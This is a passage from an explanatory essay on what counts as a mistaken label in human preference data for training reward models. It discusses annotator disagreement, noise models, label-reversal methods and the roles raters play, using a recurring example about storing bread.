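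The same two peers also accepted the reasons for "neutral", although the sentence can't be both false and undecided. They may not have contradicted themselves, because they were asked only whether each reason made sense for its label, and a person can find a reason sensible but still think the label is wrong.

### One truth per item, or one per annotator?

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) used the VariErr data to compare two statistical models of error. The first assumes that each item has a single true label. An annotator's tendency to give that label is the sum of four terms:

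μ + β + ρ + σ

- **μ** (mu) stands for the item's true label, which is the same for everyone.
- **β** (beta) is the difficulty of the item, for instance because its wording is ambiguous.
- **ρ** (rho) is the annotator's lasting tendency to get labels right or wrong, which might depend on expertise or care.
- **σ** (sigma) is the effect of passing circumstances, such as tiredness.

A further formula turns the sum into a probability of giving the correct label.

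The second model replaces μ with μ + δ, where δ is the difference between the annotator's settled reading of the item and the common one. Annotators can still make errors because of difficulty, carelessness or tiredness, but an error is now a departure from their own reading. If annotator 2 always takes "can savor" to imply delight, "entailment" is an error under the first model but not under the second.

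Nobody can observe either kind of truth directly, so Chew and colleagues used the second-round verdicts as stand-ins. They took the shared truth to be the label whose reasons received the most approvals. Under the individual truth, they counted a label as an error if the annotator who chose it rejected the reason for it. On the item about misery, "neutral" has four approvals and "entailment" has two, so annotators 2 and 4 are wrong under the shared truth. Under the individual truth, annotators 1 and 4 are wrong.

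The two definitions led to very different results for the same labels:

| | Shared truth | Individual truth |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of error on ambiguous items, relative to others | 9.05 | 0.68 |
| Variation between annotators (standard deviation) | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| Variation between items (standard deviation) | 0.74 | 0.05 |

Ambiguity raises a typical annotator's probability of error from about 6% to 35% when labels are judged against the shared truth, but lowers it from about 8% to 6% when they are judged against the individual truth.

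The standard deviations are on a logarithmic scale. Under the shared truth, an annotator one standard deviation more error-prone than average has about 1.3 times the average odds of error. Under the individual truth, the odds are 3.3 times the average, and differences between items nearly disappear.

Chew and colleagues suggest that annotators see their own decisions on ambiguous items as coherent even when others disagree. They conclude that the individual truth describes this task better. Both claims are plausible, but part of the pattern comes from how they measured ambiguity and error.

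### How much of the contrast is built in?

Chew and colleagues derived ambiguity from the annotations, so it isn't an independent property of the sentences. They count an item as ambiguous if annotators accepted reasons for more than one label, even if only one person accepted each. They say that ambiguity describes where disagreement occurs rather than causing errors.

Under the shared truth, only one label per item can be right. An ambiguous item has at least two labels that somebody gave and somebody accepted, so at least one of them must be an error, whereas an unambiguous item may have none. This guaranteed a strong link between ambiguity and error but did not determine its exact size.

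The way the individual truth is defined also creates a link in the other direction. In an item about Jesuits in Asia, all four annotators chose "contradiction", but one also chose "entailment", reasoning that both sentences suggest the speaker does not understand. Neither sentence is about a speaker's understanding, so this reason may have been meant for another item. All four annotators rejected it, including the one who gave it, so the item is unambiguous and contains an error. If that annotator had stood by the reason, the item would have been ambiguous and "entailment" would not have been an error. This pushes the odds ratio below 1 even if ambiguity does not affect how people see their own decisions.

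The shared-truth scores also have a problem. Chew and colleagues scored each label twice to imitate repeated labelling. The first score depends only on whether the label matches the shared truth. The second also depends on whether the author still accepts the reason, and counts a label that fails both tests as correct. Annotator 4's "contradiction" is thus an error by the first score but not by the second, although nobody accepted it. Because no one labelled an item twice, a difference between the scores can't show that tiredness or distraction affected anyone.

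The variation between annotators is hard to interpret because, under the individual truth, the person who gave the label also judges it. Someone with many "errors" may have labelled carelessly or may be quick to reject reasons. For example, annotator 4 rejected all five reasons, including their own, on an item about a man called Tommy who brings a picture down on "his head".

A third model helps to separate these explanations because it covers everyone's verdicts on everyone's reasons. Annotators differed a lot in how readily they accepted reasons (standard deviation 1.08) but very little in how acceptable their own reasons were to others (0.13). Much of the variation under the individual truth may therefore reflect strictness in the second round rather than mistakes in the first.

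This third model was also supposed to show which kind of truth fits the task. If items have a shared truth, differences between items should dominate. If each annotator has their own truth, differences between authors, and between particular pairs of author and judge, should be much larger than differences between items. Neither pattern appeared. The standard deviation between items was 0.97, less than between judges but more than between authors or between pairs (0.48). A mixture of the two kinds of truth seems a safer conclusion than the one Chew and colleagues draw, though they expect most tasks to be mixed. They also acknowledge that annotators may agree because they share a shortcut rather than a considered reading. With only four annotators, any estimate of how much annotators differ is rough.

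### What does standing by a reason prove?

Many of Wu's participants defended choices they never made, which may cast doubt on self-judgment as a test. Some people in such experiments may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) found that people's pupils widened when they saw the wrong picture, whether or not they reported it. VariErr avoids the main problem because nobody told annotators which reasons were theirs, so they had no choice of their own to defend unless they remembered it or recognised their writing.

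Judging your own reason as if it were a stranger's is still an imperfect test, because you may notice that it is yours. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) had 237 people solve five logic problems and give an argument for each answer. The participants then evaluated arguments that supposedly came from other people, but one was their own. Just over half said afterwards that they had noticed this.

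Of the 108 people who hadn't noticed, 60 rejected their own argument. Of those 60, 42 had first answered wrongly and 18 correctly. The other 48 accepted their own argument, though 22 of them had first answered wrongly. Rejecting one's own argument was therefore some evidence of a mistake, but accepting it was only weak evidence of being right.

Trouche and colleagues also told these people that they had originally given a different answer, which put them under more pressure to reject their arguments than the VariErr annotators faced. This may help explain why they rejected more than half of their own arguments, while the VariErr annotators stood by 89% of their reasons. The problems also had provably right answers, and without those we couldn't have told the 42 people who corrected a mistake from the 18 who abandoned a good argument.

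A verdict can also depend on which other reasons the judge sees. Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, had language models write reasons for the labels on the VariErr items, then score those reasons from 0 to 1. A Llama model gave its own reasons an average of 0.80 when it scored them one at a time, but 0.50 when it saw all its reasons for an item together. A larger Qwen model's average fell from 0.83 to 0.73. People may not react the same way, but the VariErr annotators saw everyone's reasons at once, so some may have rejected a reason they would have accepted on its own. Rejecting it is an improvement if a competing reason exposed a mistake, as may have happened with the newspaper prices, but a reason can also look worse merely because a better one is next to it.

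Zuo and colleagues also found a sign that some disowned labels were not mistakes. They trained two small models on the VariErr labels and tested how well the models predicted how 100 crowdworkers had split on other items. Removing the disowned labels from the training data made the predictions worse. Perhaps some of these labels expressed readings that other people share. But the crowdworkers made mistakes too, so a model that predicts their labels well has partly learned to predict errors.

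### The same tests for the bread labels

Suppose four raters compare the two answers about bread and write down their reasons. Two pick B because they believe the fridge slows staling. The baker picks B because it is friendlier. The fourth picks A because bread goes stale faster in the fridge. They then judge one another's reasons and reject any they think are false.

If nobody changes their mind, no label is an error by self-judgment. A is an error by peer judgment, because two of the three peers think its only reason is false, although it is true. B is not an error by peer judgment, because everyone can accept that it is friendlier. If the two raters who were wrong about staling read the fourth rater's reason and believe it, they will reject their own reasons. Even then, B isn't an error by the VariErr definition, because the baker still stands by it.

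Under guidelines that put truth first, all three labels for B would be errors. By the standard of the facts, only the two raters with the false belief could be mistaken, and only if they would have picked A without that belief. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) defines errors in preference data more narrowly, as logical inconsistencies, and treats other differences in judgment as legitimate. None of the four labels is inconsistent in itself, so a rater could be wrong about bread without making an error under this definition.

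## What does training treat as an error?

A reward model learns from all four of those bread labels in the same way, because training doesn't use the raters' reasons. Any definition of error must therefore come from a formula for how raters choose. Researchers call whatever their formula treats as random deviation "label noise", so a label can be noise under one formula but not another.

### Unlikely choices

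Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater chooses A is the logistic function of *d*, A's score minus B's:

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

With equal scores, each response has a 50% chance. A gap of 0.405 gives A a 60% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

Suppose 100 raters compare the two bread answers and 60 choose A. Training moves the gap to the value that makes the labels as a whole most probable, which is ln(60/40), or 0.405. Each label moves the gap towards the response the rater chose, in proportion to the probability the model gave the other response. At 0.405, the 60 labels for A push the gap up by 0.4 each and the 40 labels for B push it down by 0.6 each. Both sides total 24, so the gap stays where it is.

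The model therefore treats the 40 labels for B as less likely draws, not as errors, and it can't estimate the gap correctly without them. If a developer deleted them, training on the remaining labels would keep widening the gap without limit.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* shows one way to derive this formula. In the random-utility view, the quality a rater perceives in each response varies from one judgment to the next. If the difference in perceived quality follows a logistic distribution with a fixed spread, centred on the score gap, the result is the Bradley-Terry model. In this view, a rater who picks the lower-scoring response has reported what seemed better at that moment.

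Some researchers still call such choices noise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) draws 300,000 simulated labels from a Bradley-Terry model and reports that 33.6% differ from their "noiseless counterparts", the labels a rater with no randomness would give. But the Bradley-Terry model itself predicts these differences.

### A true label that gets flipped

Other models add a second source of randomness, which does represent error. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They used the Bradley-Terry formula but assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. They reasoned that people make some mistakes even when the comparison is obvious, whereas the formula alone gives almost no chance of choosing a much worse clip.

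If *P* is the Bradley-Terry probability of choosing A, the adjusted probability is 0.9 × *P* + 0.05. With a gap of 5 in A's favour, the plain formula gives B a 0.7% chance and the adjusted one gives it 5.6%, so about nine in ten choices of B would be random answers. With a gap of 0.405, the adjusted formula gives B a 41% chance, and only about one in eight choices of B would be random. Under the adjusted model, a surprising label is therefore probably a lapse when the comparison is easy, but not when it is close.

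These figures depend on the assumed 10%. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that Christiano and colleagues do not explain how they chose it, and estimates the rate from the data instead. *B-Pref* (2021) builds simulated raters with both Bradley-Terry randomness and a separate chance of flipping the answer. Researchers can look up which labels the program flipped, which they can't do with real raters.

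Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, describe labelling as two stages. The rater first forms a preference, which follows the Bradley-Terry model with probability *p*. Something then reverses the label with probability ε (epsilon). The probability of the label that ends up in the dataset is:

(1 − ε) × *p* + ε × (1 − *p*)

They say that noise usually comes from external factors, such as distraction or someone maliciously altering the data, "rather than inherent errors in human decisions". This makes the rater's own preference the standard of correctness. A slip is an error in this model, but a sincere choice based on a false belief about bread is not, because it belongs to the first stage and counts as the rater's true intention.

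Unlike many earlier methods, theirs lets ε differ between pairs and estimates it from features such as response length. To test the method, they trained models on data in which they had flipped some labels themselves. With 40% of labels flipped in one dataset, a small model trained with their method still predicted 71% of the unflipped test labels, compared with 52% for ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO). But they chose which labels to flip with the same kind of formula that the method fits, so the test shows that the method can find errors that follow such a formula, not that real raters' errors follow one.

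### Three explanations for the same split

At least three explanations fit the 60 to 40 split equally well:

- Every rater is unsure, and picks A with a probability of 60%. The score gap is 0.405.
- Every rater prefers A, but something reverses 40% of the labels at random.
- Sixty of the raters firmly prefer A and the other 40 firmly prefer B.

If a label is mistaken when it contradicts the rater's own preference, the second explanation implies 40 mistaken labels and the third implies none. The first also implies none, if we accept that a preference can be a probability. Adding more raters wouldn't show which explanation is right, because all three predict another 60 to 40 split. Measuring agreement between raters wouldn't either, because all three predict that two randomly chosen raters agree 52% of the time.

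Asking the same rater twice helps more, provided the rater doesn't simply remember the first answer:

| Explanation | Mistaken labels per 100 | Chance of the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| Every rater is unsure | 0 | 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% |
| Every rater prefers A, with random flips | 40 | 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% |
| Two groups with firm preferences | 0 | 100% |

Repetition therefore separates stable differences between raters from randomness, but it can't separate uncertainty from error. Even a hundred repetitions could look the same whether the randomness came from uncertainty, error or a mixture of the two. For example, if raters favour A with a probability of 70% and a quarter of labels get flipped, A receives 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60% of the labels, the same share as if raters favoured A with a probability of 60% and no labels were flipped.

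Easy comparisons can rule out some of these possibilities. If 40% of labels were flipped regardless of the pair, raters would appear to choose an obviously irrelevant response 40% of the time. Hosking and colleagues' raters almost never chose planted off-topic responses, so a uniform flip rate that high is implausible for them. But flips might still be rare on easy pairs and common on hard ones, a possibility Xu, Ye and colleagues wanted to allow for.

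A stable difference isn't necessarily a difference in taste. If 40 raters believe that the fridge keeps bread fresh, they may choose B every time, and their labels will match the third explanation perfectly even if those labels are factually mistaken.

A reward model trained on these labels gives A the same lead of 0.405 in all three cases, although the cases call for different responses from the developer. If raters are unsure, there is nothing to correct. If labels are flipped at random, the flips are worth preventing. If there are two groups, the developer might want a model that gives each group different answers.

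### Reversing the labels a model disagrees with

Some researchers use the reward model to decide which labels are wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, wanted to show that a language model can label most of a dataset if people label the hardest 6 to 7%. To test this they needed reliable human labels, but they believed that many were incorrect in their two datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries. They trained a reward model on all the human labels, then reversed every label for which the model gave the rejected response a higher score. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in the summary dataset. They used the result as the ground truth for all their experiments.

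*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders. If the models, on average, scored the rejected response above the preferred one, the paper treated the label as potentially incorrect.

A label counts as correct here if it fits the dominant pattern in the dataset. This helps find isolated slips. If raters nearly always prefer polite refusals to rude ones, a single label for a rude refusal may well be a misclick. But Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues themselves give two other reasons why a reward model might disagree with a label, neither of which means that the rater made a mistake. The pair may have no strong features for the model to use, or its features may conflict with stronger ones that the model has learned from other pairs.

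The procedure is circular, because the reward model learned what is correct from the same labels it is used to check. If most raters prefer long, confident answers even when they contain errors, the model will learn to score those answers higher, and its scores will contradict the labels of the few raters who noticed the errors. The procedure also finds errors where there are none. If 100 raters are all unsure and split 60 to 40 between answers A and B, a model that has learned the split perfectly will score A higher, so the developer will reverse all 40 labels for B, leaving a dataset in which all 100 labels favour A.

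The model's ranking may even contradict the majority's preference. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when raters differ in ways the data doesn't record, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability of being preferred to the alternatives. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If raters compare every pair equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%. A model with a separate score for each response will place B above A, although most raters prefer A. Reversing the labels that conflict with this ranking would overturn the majority's choice between A and B, even though no rater made a mistake.

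*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a variation in which a "gold" reward model checks labels from an unverified pool. The researchers keep a pair only if its label agrees with the gold model and at least one other judge, and they also try reversing the labels of the discarded pairs. This is less circular if the gold model learned from other, better labels, but the developer then has to explain what made those labels better.

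### Do better results show that the labels were wrong?

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues offer evidence that the reversals helped. They trained one language model on the original labels and another on the changed ones. They then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each model's responses with those of a model with no preference training.

| Labels used for training | Win rate on HH-RLHF | Win rate on summaries |
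|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| After reversals | 55.7% | 60.2% |

They conclude that the procedure corrected more labels than it spoiled. The improvement on HH-RLHF is substantial, but it shows only that Claude preferred the second model's responses. If Claude's preferences are closer to the dominant pattern than to individual raters' choices, reversing sincere minority labels would also raise the win rate.

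In its main comparison, the paper reports that its method beats training on fully human labels, with win rates of 58.1% and 55.7% on HH-RLHF. But 55.7% is the win rate for the reversed labels, so the "human" baseline appears to be the dataset in which a quarter of the human choices had already been reversed using a reward model.

A later experiment shows directly that a method can raise win rates without finding the errors. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in a set of 19,852 comparisons, so they knew which ones they had flipped. They then compared their correction method, RW-DPO, with an earlier one, PLC-DPO. Both methods reduce the influence of suspicious labels and can treat a label as partly or wholly reversed.

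When 20% of the labels were flipped, 20% of PLC-DPO's correction fell on flipped labels, about what would be expected by chance. RW-DPO did about twice as well, at 43%. Yet the resulting language models were equally good. Averaged over the three flip rates, they won 54.0% and 54.1% of comparisons against a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels, while ordinary DPO on the flipped labels won 40.7%. PLC-DPO won 53.8% even when the researchers had flipped no labels. Much of the benefit apparently came from making training less sensitive to individual labels, rather than from correcting the wrong ones.

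Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any method can detect flips from one label per pair. Suppose we know the true score gap *d*, and a label is as likely to be flipped as not. Then even the best possible test misclassifies it with probability:

1 / (1 + e^|*d*|)

This is 40% for a gap of 0.405, close to a coin toss, and about 5% for a gap of 3. Flipped labels are detectable where one response is clearly better, but preference data also contains many close comparisons.

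The method works only if most labels are reliable. Its formula fits the data equally well if we reverse every label and swap which ones we treat as trusted and which as flipped. To choose between these two interpretations, the method starts from a model trained on the labels as they stand. This is sensible if errors are rare and scattered, but if most raters share a mistake about some kind of question, the method will treat their mistaken labels as correct.

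### Counting only contradictions

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* seems to avoid these problems by counting only logical inconsistencies as errors. Each response in its dataset has a quality level of good, normal or bad, and the researchers remove a pair if its preference label favours the response with the lower level. They report that this affects fewer than 0.1% of samples. If one annotator calls a pair "good and normal" and another calls it "good and bad", the researchers treat this as legitimate disagreement, because both annotators agree on which response is better.

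A contradiction is a good sign of error if both judgments come from the same person. A rater who calls A good and B bad, and then says that B is better, must have made a mistake in one of those judgments. But in this paper's general-purpose data, the quality levels mostly come from GPT-4o, which scores each response on qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. If a human rater picks B and GPT-4o scores A higher, the two disagree, but neither is inconsistent. Removing the pair makes GPT-4o's scores the standard of correctness. For maths and code, the researchers check responses against known answers and mark wrong ones as bad, so the standard there is partly factual.

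The 0.1% figure therefore does not estimate how often people make mistakes. Part of the dataset comes from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the original ratings, and GPT-4o would be expected to agree with its predecessor. A three-level scale is also too coarse to reveal many errors. If both bread answers count as "normal", either choice is consistent, even if it was a misclick.

### How many labels can change before it shows?

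One might expect tests of a reward model to reveal any serious damage from wrong labels. Wu examined this by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs. He trained reward models of two sizes and tested them on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels.

He measured the reward signal by the margin, which is the average amount by which a model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. Halving it took 16.3% swapped labels for DeBERTa, a model with 86 million parameters, and 32.6% for Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion. Accuracy, the share of test pairs for which the model scores the chosen response higher, fell much less:

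| Share of labels swapped | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

The flip formula explains most of this. Suppose raters choose A over B 80% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.39. If we swap 30% of the labels, A's share falls to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%, and the gap shrinks by almost two thirds, to 0.49. The model still ranks A first, and accuracy depends only on the ranking. With enough data, random swaps change the ranking only when they reach half of the labels.

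Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes that cancel out. With 10% of labels swapped, the model chose a different response than the original model did on 11.3% of test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes might have happened without the swaps, since retraining a model on the same labels can also change its close decisions.

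*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found similar robustness when it replaced labels with random ones. A reward model trained on 25% random labels scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test, and one trained on 50% scored 0.757. With entirely random labels, the score fell to 0.532, close to chance. Random replacement is milder than swapping because half of the random labels match the originals.

A smaller margin may do no harm, since a developer can compensate by weakening the penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point. Wu therefore also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt, which depends only on the ranking. The benefit shrank as he swapped more labels, and vanished at 50%. Even with half the labels swapped, the reward model's scores for its picks rose with the number of responses available, as they did for every other reward model,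 so a developer who relied on those scores would have seen steady improvement. Wu measured the benefit using a reward model trained on the original labels, which gave that model's own picks an advantage.

Wu acknowledges that the original labels were already noisy. He infers that 10 to 15% of them were noise because Anthropic's researchers agreed with the dataset's raters about 63% of the time. The same agreement rate is consistent with very different error rates. If every pair has a right answer, and researchers and raters are equally accurate and err independently, each group is wrong about 25% of the time. If the researchers are always right, the raters are wrong about 37% of the time, and if all the disagreements are about taste, neither group is wrong.

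In another experiment, Wu swapped 30% of the labels, chosen by margin. Swapping the lowest-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the highest-margin pairs left it largely intact. If the lowest margins include negative ones, where a model disagrees with the label, Wu swapped much the same kind of labels that Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues reversed in the same dataset. They called this a correction and judged the result by Claude's preferences, whereas Wu called it corruption and judged the result by the original labels.

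Random swaps also poorly imitate mistakes that many raters share. If 80% of raters choose answers like B because they believe that the fridge keeps bread fresh, a reward model that favours B will match the 80% of test labels that reflect the same belief.

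## Which standard should decide?

The same label can be mistaken by one standard and correct by another, as with the rater who picked B because they believed it. To choose a standard, we need to know why the developer asked for the label.

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, each a possible reason for asking them. Raters can extend the designers' own judgment, supply evidence or exercise authority, and a label can be mistaken in a different way in each role.

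### What counts as a mistake in each role

When raters stand in for designers who don't have time to compare every pair, a label is mistaken if the designers would have chosen the other response. The designers may overrule a label whenever they like. Disagreement between raters is a warning sign because, if the designers have a settled view, at least one rater has labeled the pair wrongly.

Raters who supply evidence tell the designers something the designers don't already know. When this is a matter of fact, such as whether bread goes stale faster in the fridge, a label is mistaken if it gives the wrong answer, whatever the designers believe. Disagreement is again a warning sign, since raters who disagree can't all be right.

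Designers can't dismiss factual evidence just because they disagree with it. Suppose a designer is 80% sure that the fridge slows staling, or odds of 4 to 1. Three raters, each right 70% of the time, independently say it doesn't. Each answer multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.7, bringing them down to about 0.31 to 1, or 24%. The designer should now think the raters are probably right. But if all three were repeating the same article, their answers would count as roughly one answer, and the designer should still be about 63% sure.

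Raters can also supply evidence about a community's views, for instance on whether a joke is offensive. If their task is to judge what other people think, a label is mistaken when it misdescribes the community. If they instead form a representative sample and report their own views, a sincere report is correct even if it is unusual, and a designer who overruled it would be like a pollster changing people's answers. Disagreement in such a sample is part of the finding. If the joke would offend 30% of the community, a unanimous sample would misrepresent the community's views.

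Raters with authority decide how the model should behave. Coyne distinguishes this from evidence, where what raters say gives designers a reason to believe something. Authority gives designers a reason to act because of who the raters are. Only a group of raters can have it, and the group has to be a random or representative selection of the public. The company probably also has to agree to be bound by the group. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature".

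When a rater has the authority to decide, their label works like a vote. It is mistaken if it doesn't record what the rater decided, or if it doesn't answer the question. A vote on whether a response is harmful, for example, has to express a reasonable view of harmfulness. Designers can't overturn a label just because they would have voted differently. Disagreement among raters isn't a sign of error either, since people hold votes because they disagree.

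A company can also consult the public without giving it authority. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about how OpenAI's models should behave. Their views largely matched the company's Model Spec, and OpenAI made changes in response to the disagreements. If OpenAI was free to reject those changes, the respondents provided evidence about public opinion but had no authority.

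### Do real projects fit the roles?

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, and OpenAI selected raters partly for their agreement with its researchers. But Ouyang and colleagues write that they were also aligning the model to the preferences of the raters and of the customers who supplied the prompts. They don't claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

The researchers also asked raters for evidence in some of their instructions. When two responses were untruthful or harmful in different ways, raters had to consider which was more likely to harm an end user, and researchers can be wrong about that. The researchers also asked applicants to name the groups for which they could identify sensitive speech. Coyne considers this inconsistent with extension, but it may be consistent if the researchers wanted raters to recognise what those groups would find sensitive.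 In that case, they would have been trying to track something outside their own opinions.

Coyne cites the project that produced Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset as evidence. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They assessed the roughly 20 raters who had produced about 80% of the data on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, not on whether they agreed with the researchers. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd".

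This largely supports Coyne's reading, but the instructions were less open than Coyne suggests. The researchers told raters to be suspicious of web links, never to reward a false statement, and to expect the assistant to refuse highly inappropriate requests politely. They also discussed difficult cases with raters on Slack, which Coyne notes made the raters' judgments less independent. Bai and colleagues report that raters often preferred responses containing links that didn't work. If the links were invented, those labels broke the instructions, though the researchers hadn't expected much fact-checking.

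The project also shows that disagreement can be a poor sign of a mistaken label, even when raters supply evidence. When raters reviewed each other's conversations, those who had discussed difficult topics often got lower agreement scores. A developer who removed those raters would have lost labels on the hardest questions.

Bai and colleagues said their goal was to test training techniques, not to find out what helpfulness is. For that purpose, labels mainly have to be consistent enough to learn from. Bai and colleagues left open how deployed models should behave, and suggested that an independent organisation could collect preference data with input from a wider range of stakeholders. Data collected that way would come closer to having the authority to settle which labels are mistaken.

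For authority, Coyne's example is a method for training classifiers, which Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, tested on toxic comments. Their data came from 17,280 people, who had rated social media comments from 0 to 4. The method works as follows:

1. A model learns to predict how each of these people would rate a new comment.
2. The person building the classifier describes a jury, for example six women and six men.
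3. The program fills the seats at random from people who fit the description, and averages their predicted ratings.
4. It repeats this with 100 different juries and uses the median result.

Sixteen moderators of online communities designed juries that changed about 14% of an ordinary classifier's verdicts. The changes tended to affect more divisive comments: two people who had rated the same comment disagreed 46% of the time when the verdict changed, compared with 37% when it stayed the same.

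Coyne calls this authority because it makes explicit whose views count. But Coyne's own account requires a random or representative jury, and the person building the classifier can choose one that is neither. Seven moderators also said they had given groups more or less say on the jury according to their relevant experience or knowledge, which is a reason to treat jurors' views as evidence.

The jurors also never see the comments; the model predicts their votes. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, so a predicted vote can be mistaken because the juror would have voted differently. Most of the authority seems to rest with whoever designs the jury. Gordon and colleagues warn that platforms could use juries to avoid blame, and insist that the organisation remains responsible. They also describe an online community choosing its jury together, which fits the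 idea of authority better.

### What happens when a project mixes roles?

If a project never settles on a role for its raters, there may be no answer to whether a label is wrong. Suppose the instructions require only that responses be "harmless", and a user asks for a joke about priests. One rater rejects the joke because the company probably wouldn't want it. Another accepts it because nobody in their community would mind. Each label may be correct for the role its rater assumed. To call one a mistake, we would need to know which role the developer intended, and the developer may never have decided.

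Coyne suspects that such confusion partly explains why raters often disagree. This fits Röttger and colleagues' finding that people given only a short definition of hate speech seemed to fall back on their own views. A more direct test would be to give randomly chosen groups of raters instructions that specify different roles, and check whether agreement rises within each group.

Coyne thinks authority and extension can't be combined, because representatives a company selects for agreeing with it are no longer independent. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, since a label can't always match both what the designers think and what is true. But the two are compatible if the designers want raters to follow the truth, or the community's standards, instead of the designers' current opinions.

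The most plausible combination is to treat labels as both authority and evidence. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund's point that we have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are randomly selected. When a jury convicts an innocent person, its verdict is binding but mistaken. Similarly, a label can be valid as a vote even if the answer it favors is false, so a project that uses labels in both roles has to judge validity and truth separately.

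### The bread label in each role

The example here is the rater who picked B because they believed it but would pick A after learning the facts. The guidelines put truth first. In the table, the column headings show which response each standard favours, and the cells show how much that standard matters in each role.

| Rater's role | Own preference: B | Guidelines: A | Facts: A | Reflective judgment: A | Is the label mistaken? |
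|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Doesn't matter | Decide, if they say what the designers want | Matter if the designers want the truth | Doesn't matter | Yes |
| Evidence about bread | Doesn't matter | Only define the question | Decide | Doesn't matter | Yes |
| Evidence about what people like | Decides | Only define the question | Matter only if the project wants informed views | Matters only if the project wants considered views | No |
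| Authority for the public | Decides for now | Bind only if legitimate | A reason to ask again | A reason to ask again | No, but it may need a new vote |

The table would have different entries for the baker's label. That label would mislead a developer who took it as evidence about bread, but as a vote it is valid and gives no reason to ask again.

A slip is an error whether the label is an imitation of the designers, a piece of testimony, a poll answer or a vote, because in each case the label has to record what the rater meant to say. A slip can still give the designers the label they wanted, as when they want A and a rater who believes B is better selects A by accident. That label makes the rater look better informed than they are.

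Breaking the guidelines is an error only if the rater ought to follow them. Designers can set the rules for raters who judge on their behalf, but when raters are there to supply evidence, designers can tell them only what to judge, not what to conclude. If the designers wrote in the guidelines that a fridge keeps bread fresh, labels that followed the guidelines would be evidence of what the designers believed, not of how well bread keeps in a fridge.

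When raters have the authority to decide a question, a rule can overrule them only if it has authority of its own. A company can't ask the public how its chatbot should discuss religion and then reject the votes that conflict with a company policy the public never accepted. OpenAI argues that explicit rules give more people "something concrete to examine, question, and improve". Publishing a rule does make it easier to challenge, but it doesn't give the public a say in it. In Collective Constitutional AI, by contrast, members of the public voted on the rules. In Coyne's view, applying such rules extends the judgment of the people who chose them, so a label that broke one could be mistaken even if the company liked it.

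Raters may have the right to decide how a chatbot answers and still be misinformed about the facts. A representative panel, for example, might vote for B because most of its members wrongly believe that the fridge keeps bread fresh.

### Correct the label, ask again or leave it?

If the raters are extending the designers' judgment, the designers can correct a misinformed rater's label, though they should first check that they aren't misinformed themselves. If the label is evidence about a fact, they can replace it with an answer from a better source. Telling the raters the answer and asking again would add no evidence about that fact, because the raters might only repeat what they were told. If the label is evidence about what people like, the designers should leave it unchanged. They can ask separately what people would like if they knew the facts.

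If the raters have the authority to decide, it seems best to show them the facts and ask again. Changing their votes would take the decision away from them, but keeping a result that rests on a false belief may not give them what they wanted.

The new vote has to include everyone, not just the people who chose B. Suppose 100 raters have no preference between A and B, and 50 of them happen to pick B. If the developer asks only those 50 again, about 25 will switch by chance, and A will have about 75 votes although nobody has learned anything.

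One objection to overruling people is that it is paternalistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines it as interfering with someone against their will, on the ground that this will benefit or protect them. Changing a hired rater's label hardly fits that definition, since the rater can still store bread however they like. The objection is stronger when an assistant learns from its own user's choices. If the user picks B and the developer changes the choice to A for the user's own good, the developer is deciding what the user will read.

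*Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) describes two arguments against such interference. One is that allowing it tends to do more harm than good in the long run. Developers who are allowed to correct users' preferences will sometimes get the facts wrong, or mistake a taste like the baker's for ignorance. The other is that people have a right to make their own choices, even when interfering would have good results.

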